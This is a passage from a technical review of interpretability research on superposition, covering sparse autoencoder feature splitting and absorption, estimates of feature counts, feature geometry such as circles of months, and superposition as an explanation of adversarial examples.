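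Their list of problems includes features that never activate, duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change when the same training starts from a different random seed. The last problem matters for the evidence from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues treated agreement between runs as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. Between their two transformers, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. If dictionaries vary with the random seed even on a single model, some of their features are products of the training run, and agreement supports only the features that recur across runs.

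Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs, has made a related criticism. He thinks they probably do not learn the features that matter most to how a network functions. They find directions that can be separated in the activations, which need not be the ones the network uses. He also suspects that the features they learn are too fine-grained.

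## Feature splitting and the number of features

Sharkey's criticism that SAE features are too fine-grained depends on there being a right level of detail. That seemed a safe assumption in 2022. The toy model has a fixed list of features, and Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day write out the corresponding list for a language model. Results since October 2023 have made it less clear what such a list would contain and whether it would have a definite length.

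### Why a complete list mattered

Many safety claims are about the absence of something. To be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, researchers would have to rule out every way it might do so, including ways nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues believed that the ability to "enumerate over all features" would be a significant step towards such claims. They thought a model that understands the world has to represent bad behaviour, including deception, so they hoped to show only that a deception feature plays no role in certain computations.

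*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that understanding a network on only a narrow range of inputs would not be enough for safety, because a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. This partial understanding might be possible while ignoring superposition, since features that tend to occur together in the paper's toy networks often end up nearly perpendicular to one another.

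Superposition makes it hard to get a complete list of a network's features. Without it, researchers could find one meaningful direction, subtract it from the activations and look for the next in what remained. In superposition the directions overlap, so subtracting one also removes part of many others.

Their working definition of a feature, something that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, causes a further problem. If larger networks keep giving neurons to finer distinctions, the number of features depends on how large "sufficiently large" is.

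### Three ways to count features

In December 2022, Conjecture proposed three signs that a dictionary has reached the right size:

- Dead features, which never activate. On artificial data these almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true list.
- A flat stretch in the loss. As the sparsity penalty increases, the reconstruction error stays about the same for a while and then jumps. On artificial data, the autoencoder recovered the true features in the flat stretch. A dictionary that is too small has no such stretch, because any sparsity makes its reconstructions worse.
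- Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, as described earlier.

On Conjecture's small language model, even the largest dictionary had no dead features. Taken at face value, this meant that the 256-dimensional model had more than 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension. Conjecture called the evidence very weak, and Sharkey later regretted publishing a number because many people read too much into it.

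Results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that dead features are a poor guide to the right dictionary size. Dead features became common when Templeton and colleagues went from 1 million to 4 million features, so Conjecture's sign would put the right size between the two. Yet their dictionary of 34 million had far more active features and still lacked features for things that were clearly part of the model's knowledge. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, so many of these probably result from how the autoencoder learns rather than from the number of features in the model.

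### How one feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same 512 neurons, with the same sparsity penalty. The dictionary with 512 features had one specific to base64 text, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

The base64 feature in the smallest dictionary seems to respond to every token of a base64 string. The next dictionary has three base64 features, which seem to divide those tokens among them. One prefers letters and another prefers digits. The third had no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the strongest examples for all three features and found readable text only in the examples for the third.

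The letter and digit features predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is normally followed by something else. The transformer can therefore predict better by distinguishing digit tokens from letter tokens.

Features for the word "the" split in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a machine learning version does the same for "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Features at one dictionary size can both split and merge at the next, so they do not form a tree.

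Bricken and colleagues reasonably take these different predictions as a sign that the finer features are meaningful, but the predictions do not show that the transformer itself has a separate feature for each case. In a one-layer transformer, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its direction. If the transformer had one feature for "the" and another for gravitation, a dictionary direction halfway between them would favour both nouns and words about gravitation. "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" are both, so they would rank near the top even without a separate feature for the combination. Telling the two possibilities apart would require checking whether the combined feature's effect is sharper than the sum of the two separate effects.

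### Clusters of similar features

To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited room, and that many of these features form clusters with very similar directions. A dictionary that is too small would cover each cluster with a few general features, while a larger one could separate the members.

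Suppose two features never occur together, always have a strength of 1, and have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9. A single dictionary direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.97, with each. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, it reconstructs either feature with a squared error of 0.05, so giving each feature its own direction would reduce the error by 0.05 each time one of them appears. Using the extra direction for an unrelated feature of strength 1 that the dictionary lacks would reduce the error by 1 each time that feature appears. So splitting the pair reduces the SAE's total error more only if the two features combined appear more than 20 times as often as the unrelated feature.

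The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries fit this pattern. A "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary of 1 million features becomes two features in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features in the smallest. As a dictionary grows, it divides common topics more finely and adds features for new ones.

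The arithmetic does not depend on superposition, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can lie in a two-dimensional space that contains no other features. Splitting therefore shows how an SAE uses its latents, but not whether the network has too few dimensions for its features.

### Did the 2022 paper foresee this?

Elhage and colleagues studied correlated features in a toy network. When two features tended to appear together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room. With less room, it put them as close together as possible, and with less still, it merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and did not represent the difference between them. This resembles a small dictionary that returns one general feature in place of several specific ones. But the toy network itself merged the features, whereas Bricken and colleagues suggest that the network keeps them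 apart and a small dictionary merges them.

In some cases, the toy results also suggest the opposite. When two features never appeared together, the toy network tended to give them directions with a negative overlap, such as opposite ones. The letter and digit features mostly respond to different tokens, as do the features for "the" in different subjects. The toy results would lead us to expect such features to point away from each other, but Bricken and colleagues found that related features have similar directions.

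Bricken and colleagues suggest that features are close together mainly because they have similar effects. Two features that make the same next tokens more likely need similar directions, because the rest of the transformer reads both through the same weights. This could not have appeared in the toy model, which has a separate output for each feature, so no two features share an effect. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had previously pictured features as spaced roughly evenly, and that the toy theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem".

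Conjecture came closer to a prediction. In its December 2022 report, it argued that dictionaries of different sizes should disagree if one is too small, because the small one would learn combinations of probably correlated features, or only the most common features. Conjecture made this point in an argument about how to count features, not as a forecast about language models. But it did so ten months before Bricken and colleagues described splitting, and both parts of the claim match what researchers later saw.

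The cluster explanation dates from October 2023 and appeared along with the result it explains. The team had seen the clusters before they offered the explanation, so it is an accommodation. Rival accounts would also have led people to expect splitting, because any method that sorts things into groups will return finer groups if we ask for more of them. It was therefore unlikely to surprise anyone that the San Francisco feature split in a much larger model, although Bricken and colleagues had suggested beforehand that looking at coarse features first and finer ones later would suit larger models.

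The explanation had two implications that could have turned out false. The first is that a small dictionary covers "approximately the same territory" as the ideal set, only less specifically, and so can summarize the model. The earthquake features count against this, at least in that neighbourhood, because the smallest dictionary seems to have missed the topic altogether. The second is that splitting should stop once every feature in a cluster has its own direction. Nobody had seen it stop in the dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, but that does not refute the conjecture, since the ideal set could be much larger. The repair was therefore theoretically progressive, though other accounts share its only confirmed implication.

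### Does splitting ever stop?

Bricken and colleagues also considered that some features might be continuous families of directions, which no finite list of directions describes uniquely. If a network stored the time of day as a point on a circle in two dimensions, for example, a dictionary could divide the circle into 12 directions, or 24, or 1,000, and each direction would have a sensible interpretation, such as "about three o'clock".

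The sparsity penalty can also cause splitting, because it can favor a single direction for a combination that the network represents as a sum, as with "the" and "physics". The table shows what I think each account implies.

| Account of splitting | What should happen as the dictionary grows | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of distinct features | Splitting continues until each feature has its own direction, then stops | Much larger dictionaries for a small network |
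| Continuous families | Splitting never has to stop | Checking whether activations between two neighbouring directions are as common as activations along them |
| Combinations that the penalty rewards | Splitting continues as long as common combinations remain | Using a method that does not charge extra for describing an activation with two features |

These accounts can all be right about different features. The disagreement matters because the superposition hypothesis compares the number of features with the number of dimensions. If we counted 1,000 directions on the circle as 1,000 features, we would conclude that the network had packed 1,000 features into two dimensions, when it had only stored a two-dimensional quantity in two dimensions. A count supports the hypothesis only if the counted properties can vary separately. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that in some versions of the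 theory, the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. In other versions, a true number exists, but getting it wrong does little harm because a dictionary of the wrong size still shows the features at a coarser level.

### Gaps in general features

Bricken and colleagues reported another problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features. In a random sample of text, their main Arabic feature did not respond to five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). A different feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. They found that other gaps in a main feature's responses often had a similar cause.

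Researchers now use the term feature absorption for cases where a general feature stops responding to some of its inputs because a more specific feature responds to them instead. This can happen because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has a feature for Arabic text and a perpendicular feature for the prefix "al-", which only appears in Arabic text, and both have a strength of 1. A dictionary with those two directions uses both on every "al-" token, for a penalty of 2. If the "al-" direction is replaced with one halfway between the two, the dictionary can describe an "al-" token with the new direction alone, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty on other Arabic tokens is 1 with either dictionary, and both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

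Training therefore favours the dictionary with the gap, even if there is no room for extra features. This results from the training method, so it is not evidence for or against superposition. But it undermines the kind of safety claim that Elhage and colleagues hoped to make. A researcher who monitored one clear feature for deception could miss a particular kind of deception that had its own feature.

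### The part that dictionaries leave out

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of each activation. To measure how much this matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in their transformer with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the resulting loss with the loss from deleting the layer's output. A dictionary of 4,096 features kept 79% of the layer's benefit, and one 32 times larger, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%.

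They warned against reading too much into these percentages because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last. Many features could therefore still be missing at 94.5%.

Some of the error would remain even in a dictionary with every feature, because the L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature strengths. When an SAE gives 1.5 for a true strength of 2, as in the earlier example, the squared error is 0.25 out of 4, or about 6%. If activations also contain something that is not a sum of a few directions, a larger dictionary might reduce the error from that part without ever describing it well. We therefore can't use the share of variance that an SAE leaves out (up to 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet) to work out how many features are missing.

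### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues found a way to estimate which concepts a dictionary will miss. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs and dozens of individual streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The team suspected that the missing boroughs appeared too rarely in the text, and tested the idea on 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

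For each concept, they gave the model a short text that ended with the concept's name and took the five most active features. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the features was specific to the concept. A feature explained as mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman did not count as a feature for Feynman, but one explained as mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, narrowly qualified. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching a sample of similar text for its name. This gives false matches for an element such as lead, whose name has other meanings.

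Common concepts almost always had a feature, and very rare ones almost never did. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active features. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million active features, that frequency was slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of active features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

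They also concluded, though nobody had tested it, that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should require a dictionary with about a billion active features. Their largest dictionary had about 1/85 as many. They reasoned that if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would increase by a factor of roughly 85 × 85, or about 7,000, if the share of dead features stayed the same.

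This is the clearest numerical prediction about the number of features in this literature, but it gives the superposition hypothesis little support, because an SAE with a limited number of features reduces its loss most by learning common ones, whether or not their directions overlap. Word frequencies tend to follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. If concepts follow the same law and a dictionary of N features contains the N most common ones, the rarest will have a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mentioned Zipf's law as a possible explanation. Conjecture had noted in 2022 that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features, but gave no formula.

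Zipf's law does not explain why the crossing point falls so close to 1/N, when it could have been 10 or 100 times higher or lower. A test on another model could contradict this part of the rule most easily. The rule rests on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, all from the paper that stated it. Anyone could check it with little compute by training several dictionaries on a small open model and counting which concepts have features. Under the dating used here, the rule is an after-the-fact fit to the Claude 3 Sonnet results, while the forecast about a billion features is a prediction for later work.

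It would also help to know whether the model's training data or the SAE's matters. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data. One could test this by training two SAEs of the same size on the same model and giving one of them extra text about London. If only that SAE finds the missing boroughs, the threshold depends on the SAE's training data and is only weak evidence of how the model stores its knowledge.

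The rule suggests that a complete list of features would be very long, and that actual lists will be least complete for rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, and presumed that these people's names appear much less than once in a million tokens. A harmful behaviour that people seldom write about could be just as rare. Even if a dictionary had no feature for it, the model might still be able to represent it, because several features can describe a concept together. As Templeton and colleagues note, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City, even if the dictionary had no feature dedicated to the city.

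## Feature geometry, from polytopes to circles and clusters

The arrangement of a network's feature directions determines which features interfere with one another, and even a complete list of the features would not show it. Elhage and colleagues found such regular arrangements in their toy networks that they doubted the result. Researchers have since found different regular arrangements in language models, and in 2026 two groups traced these to patterns in the training text.

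### Fractions of a dimension

The 2022 result comes from toy networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. Every feature was equally important, equally rare and independent of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained the networks at many levels of sparsity and calculated how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including i itself, points along that direction. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that the network drops has a dimensionality of 0.

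In an antipodal pair, two features point in opposite directions along one line, so W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. For either feature, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has 1/2 of a dimension. In a regular pentagon of five features, each feature overlaps by 0.309 with each neighbour and by −0.809 with each of the other two. The numerator is still 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension.

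As features became rarer, the fractions collected at a few values, each corresponding to a particular shape, rather than falling smoothly as one might expect.

| Dimensionality | Shape | Features | Dimensions they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 |

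The fraction in each row is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. A 30-dimensional network made entirely of antipodal pairs would therefore represent 60 of the 400 features, and one made of square antiprisms would represent 80.

Elhage and colleagues compared the shapes to solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. Interference between features takes the place of the repulsion. Five electrons settle into a triangular bipyramid, which would suggest five features with 3/5 of a dimension each. The toy networks instead had three features with 2/3 of a dimension and two with 1/2, because a triangular bipyramid is a triangle plus an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Features in perpendicular parts of the space don't interfere, so a large network's arrangement can consist of small separate shapes.

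"Toy Models of Superposition" said that its polytope structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The paper's tests showed how much the structure depends on the features being identical. Five features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When one feature was made rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement dropped it and placed the other four in two antipodal pairs. The features of a language model differ in frequency by far more than that.

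### Features that occur together

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features end up perpendicular, side by side or merged, depending on how much room there is. They tested this by grouping features into sets whose members were either all active or all absent, with each active feature given its own random strength. The finding rests on more realistic assumptions than the polytopes do, because it doesn't require identical features and because features in real data are correlated.

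With two linked pairs in two dimensions, the network made the members of each pair perpendicular. With three pairs, it placed the six features around a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. All six stayed separate when the pairs were active in less than about 5% of inputs. Between 5% and 15%, the members of one pair merged into a single direction, and between 25% and 50%, all three pairs merged this way. Above 50%, the solution was close to principal component analysis (PCA).

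Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. PCA works better as features become more correlated, and superposition works better as they become rarer.

They also claimed that correlations strongly influence which features share dimensions, so separately trained networks might arrange their features similarly. Edward Stevinson and colleagues measured this in small networks in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They trained ten networks under each set of conditions and compared the angles between the same features in different networks. The correlation between networks' angles was about 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs and between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations linked all the features. This confirms a claim published three years earlier, though only in toy networks.

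### What researchers saw in language models

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and months of the year in order around circles. In the same year, Kiho Park and colleagues reported that the members of a category form the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model represents a count of characters along a curved, rippled line, often called the counting manifold. According to Karkada and colleagues, whose theory is covered later in this section, the model uses the curve to count up and down.

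Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish the simplices from the toy polytopes they resemble. The corners of a triangle in the toy network are independent features that happen to share a plane, whereas those in a language model are members of one category, and an explanation must also account for the relation between them. They also write that researchers have found circles and clusters in real models rather than regular polytopes.

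Elhage and colleagues had considered features with more than one dimension. They refer readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", but the paper's appendices cover only nonlinear compression and compressed sensing. In the main text, they write that it would be interesting to consider the trade-off with PCA for continuous features, such as one that occurs in different rotations. The paper therefore allowed for circles and curves but did not predict where they would appear.

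The findings on correlated features come closer to a prediction. January appears in the same texts as February more often than it does with August. If a crowded network puts features that often occur together side by side and features that rarely do opposite each other, the twelve months should form a ring in calendar order. Researchers could have worked this out in September 2022, but nobody appears to have written it down before the circles were found.

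### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues, a group at Imperial College London, turned this idea into a proper account. They begin with the toy network's output for feature i, which has two parts inside the ReLU apart from the bias:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i}(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference. In the 2022 picture, the sum is noise that the network has to keep small or remove with the ReLU. But if features are correlated, the other features carry information about feature i, and the sum can help reconstruct it.

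The months of the year are an example. Twelve directions, one per month, are spaced evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, so two months k steps apart have an overlap of (1/6)cos(30°k). If the mix of months in a text follows the seasons, a text centred on January has a strength of 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and so on down to −1 for July, where negative means less than average. Without the ReLU and the bias, January contributes 1/6 to its own output, and the other eleven months contribute 5/6, because the squares of their cosines add up to 5. January's output is therefore exactly 1, and the other eleven outputs also equal their inputs exactly.

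The network stores twelve features in two dimensions without error, even though five-sixths of each output is interference. This is possible because the features' strengths vary in only two independent ways. If a text mentions only January, the output is 0.17 for January and 0.14 for December and February, so the outputs barely distinguish the three months.

The circle also needs smaller weights. Its directions have a total squared length of 2, compared with 12 for twelve features with directions of length 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should therefore push networks toward such arrangements. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated like the months, a network with a ReLU formed the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it formed antipodal pairs, as in 2022, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction.

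### The same network trained on real text

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a data set they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They divided Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block. Each word counts as a feature, so the researchers know the true features, as in the toy model. They then trained the 2022 network on about 1.6 million blocks.

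With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as sports terms and proper names, formed clusters. The clusters faded as the network grew to 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with. When "December" and "Christmas" both appear in a block, interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

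The network depends heavily on context to reconstruct the word "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real blocks of text, the network explained more than half of the word's variation, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the blocks that contained the word. The ReLU is still needed to suppress "Beatles" when related words appear without it.

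The 800-dimensional network also provides evidence for the older mechanism. With a reconstruction-quality threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The total is nearly six words per dimension, far more than a linear network could recover with uncorrelated features, and the words that needed the ReLU account for almost all of the excess.

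These are all small networks. The team repeated the work on a second collection of text and trained a two-layer transformer, which also developed clusters and a circle of months. But the transformer was trained to output which words had appeared so far, a task close to the original one and unlike ordinary next-word prediction. The team did not test the account on a pretrained language model.

The correlation account also fits some clusters better than others. San Francisco and earthquakes often appear in the same texts, so correlation could explain why their features are neighbours. Bricken and colleagues' explanation, that neighbouring features have similar effects on the next token, also covers the base64 features for letters and digits, which are mostly active on different tokens. The correlation account covers these too if features count as occurring together when they appear in the same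 passage, but not if they must be active on the same token. Prieto and colleagues used whole passages, whereas a language model's activations belong to single tokens. Pairs of features that have similar effects but rarely share a passage would help to separate the two explanations.

### Circles from word counts alone

A second theory explains the circles without superposition. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from how often two words appear near each other compared with chance. They assume that, for the names of months, this depends only on the time between the two months, so January and March are related in the same way as June and August. The assumption held well when they checked it against real text.

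In a 12×12 table of the figures for the twelve months, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, the basic patterns that make it up, are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models learn the largest of these patterns. The slowest sine and cosine together trace a circle over the year, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form a rippled open curve instead.

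The theory also gives the size of each ripple. Suppose the association between two words decays exponentially with the gap between them, at a rate set by a number σ, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. For many evenly spaced words, the nth wave then has amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the second wave is 52% as large as the first, and the third is 35% as large. The single number σ, which researchers can estimate from text, determines the whole series. This is much more specific than the claim that the months form a circle.

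Karkada and colleagues report that the calculated shapes closely match those in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. They also derived how quickly a linear probe's error in reading a year should fall as it uses more of the waves, and confirmed this in word embeddings. To their surprise, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season and so still carry information about the calendar. This explanation came after the result, but it fits the position of "Christmas" and "summer" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

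None of this requires a shortage of dimensions, since the main results assume that the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are independent patterns in the table of word counts. One could therefore derive both the circle of months and the ripples without the concept of superposition.

### A shape can appear without the model using it

Some circles come from neither source. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and a second to identify whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so there were no correlations to copy. The first still developed circles, and the second developed a map. The researchers say these networks store values that later layers need for the calculation, such as the sine of an angle or a city's longitude. When they kept only the directions that carried these values,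 accuracy stayed above 93% in both networks. Without those directions, it fell to 3% for the sums and 22% for the cities.

They propose telling such circles from those that come from correlations by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. The distinction also affects the linear representation hypothesis. A circle of months can arise from twelve ordinary one-dimensional features, so it need not count against the hypothesis. A direction that stores a cosine is harder to reconcile with Olah's 2024 version, in which a longer vector means a more intense feature, because doubling a cosine of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is not the cosine of any real angle.

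It is harder to tell what a shape is used for in large language models. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined two-digit addition and multiplication in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model, layer and concept, they asked whether they could read the concept from the activations, what shape it formed, whether the shape belonged to that concept, and whether changing it changed the model's answer.

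The question about belonging matters because arithmetic concepts determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit may really represent the 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shapes again. Of 1,330 cases, 81% failed this test, and only 46 passed on all four questions. The test is strict, and it covered one prompt format and one position in the prompt. The study considered only lines, circles, helices and similar curves, so it could not have found the 2022 polytopes.

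By these standards, the evidence for circles of months in language models is incomplete. The match that Karkada and colleagues found shows that the circles have the right form, but not that a model uses them when someone asks which month comes five months after November.

### Is the repair progressive?

The 2026 account by Prieto and colleagues keeps the core claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, but changes the auxiliary assumption that interference between features is noise. Prieto and colleagues wrote it long after the Claude 3 Sonnet results of May 2024 and named circles and clusters as the facts they wanted to explain, so those facts are not use-novel. The table lists the account's main implications, and the last column gives a judgement about the rival theory based on word counts.

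| Implication | Where researchers have confirmed it | Does the theory of word counts imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Months form a circle | Language models, before the account existed | Yes |
| Related words form clusters | Language models, before the account existed | Probably |
| Context improves the reconstruction of a word | Small networks | It does not address this |
| Weight decay strengthens clusters | Small networks | It does not address this |
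| Months become perpendicular as the network gets more room | Small networks | No |
| Rarer groups of words keep their shape for longer | Small networks | No |

The last four rows make the change theoretically progressive. It is also empirically progressive for small networks, but the predictions and their tests first appeared in the same paper, so the predictions do not count as made in advance under the dating rule used here. For language models, every confirmed result was already known, and word counts explain it at least as well.

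Part of the change is in terminology. Prieto and colleagues use "linear superposition" for cases in which a linear decoder can recover overlapping features, and say that PCA can be viewed as a form of superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had used PCA to explain why linear networks do not have superposition. Calling PCA superposition does not add to the evidence that networks store more features than they have dimensions. In the 800-dimensional network, 522 words were in linear superposition, fewer than the number of dimensions.

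The row about room offers the best test because the two theories disagree there. If the circle of months is a way to save space, as the correlation account holds, it should weaken as a network gets more room per feature, whereas under the word-count theory it should remain at any number of dimensions. The Pythia models range in width from 512 dimensions in the smallest that Huben and colleagues studied to 4,096 in the one Kumar and colleagues used, so researchers could measure the angles between the months at each size. If the circle faded with width, that would be the first new fact about language models to come from the repair. A persistent circle would be harder to interpret, since a wider model may also learn more features and be just as crowded.

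## Adversarial examples as a consequence of superposition

Interference between features seldom adds up on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could choose an input that makes it add up. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested in 2022 that superposition might help explain adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a network but not a person. Several groups have since tested the idea, with mixed results outside small synthetic networks.

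### How small changes add up

In the toy model, the table WᵀW shows how much each input feature affects each output. If the network gives the first feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, the row for that feature is (1, 0, 0, …), and no other feature affects its output. In superposition the row is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε is a small overlap with another feature.

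Suppose the first feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, positively or negatively. If each of the others changes by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the first output, that output rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, although the first feature has not changed. Without superposition, the output would not change. On ordinary data, most of the 100 features are absent and the contributions of the rest partly cancel. A slightly negative bias can remove what remains, but a coordinated change can exceed the bias.

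By the same algebra, ignoring the ReLU and the bias, an alteration of length δ can shift an output by at most δ times the length of its row. If every feature has a direction of length 1, the squared length of the row is 1 divided by the feature's dimensionality (its share of a dimension). In a pentagon, each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, so the squared length is 2.5 and the worst squared error in an output is 2.5 times as large as it would be with perpendicular directions. We should therefore expect vulnerability in toy networks to grow with the number of features per dimension, and finding that it does is mostly a check on the algebra.

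Elhage and colleagues point out that more training data might not make models less vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the data are sparse, superposition is the best solution even with unlimited data, and the vulnerability comes with it.

### The experiment of 2022

They tested this on toy networks by calculating the most harmful change to each input, with the change limited to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

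"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports a brief trial of adversarial training, in which a network trains on altered inputs to learn to resist them. This reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the alterations were 80% as long as the input, which the paper describes as unsatisfying. The researchers did not pursue it further because of the cost.

Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted compelling theories that did not involve superposition. But they listed four consequences one could draw from a "superposition maximalist stance". The dates in the table are those of earlier papers that Gorton and Lewis (2025) cite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

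| Consequence | Why superposition would lead to it | Earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples exist | Small changes to many features add up | 2014, 2015 |
| Robust networks perform worse | They have to give up superposition and represent fewer features | 2019 |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Fewer features share neurons | 2019 |
| An attack on one network often works on another | Correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features similarly | 2015, 2017 |

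All four were known by 2022, so superposition explained them only after the fact. The first has some claim to use-novelty, because the superposition hypothesis came from research on neurons and nobody needed adversarial examples to arrive at it. Explaining the fourth also requires assuming that correlations determine the arrangement of features. None of the four is strong evidence for superposition, because other theories already explained them.

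The new claim was that changing the amount of superposition in a network should change its robustness, and vice versa. For toy networks, the claim and its first tests appeared in the same paper. For real networks, the claim was on record well before anyone tested it, and before the Claude 3 Sonnet results of May 2024, but only as a view a maximalist would hold.

### Non-robust features and other explanations

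The best-known alternative comes from a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, summarises it as the view that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer on ordinary data but do not survive small alterations. On this account, an adversarial example changes patterns that help the network predict correctly, even though people don't use them.

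Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a second network on them. The second network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that such alterations combine interfering pieces of useful computation. They proposed this explanation after the result was known, and it seems to require the two networks to have similar patterns of interference.

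The non-robust account also leads us to expect the other facts in the table. A robust network performs worse because it gives up useful patterns, and the patterns it keeps are closer to the ones people use. Attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data pick up the same brittle patterns.

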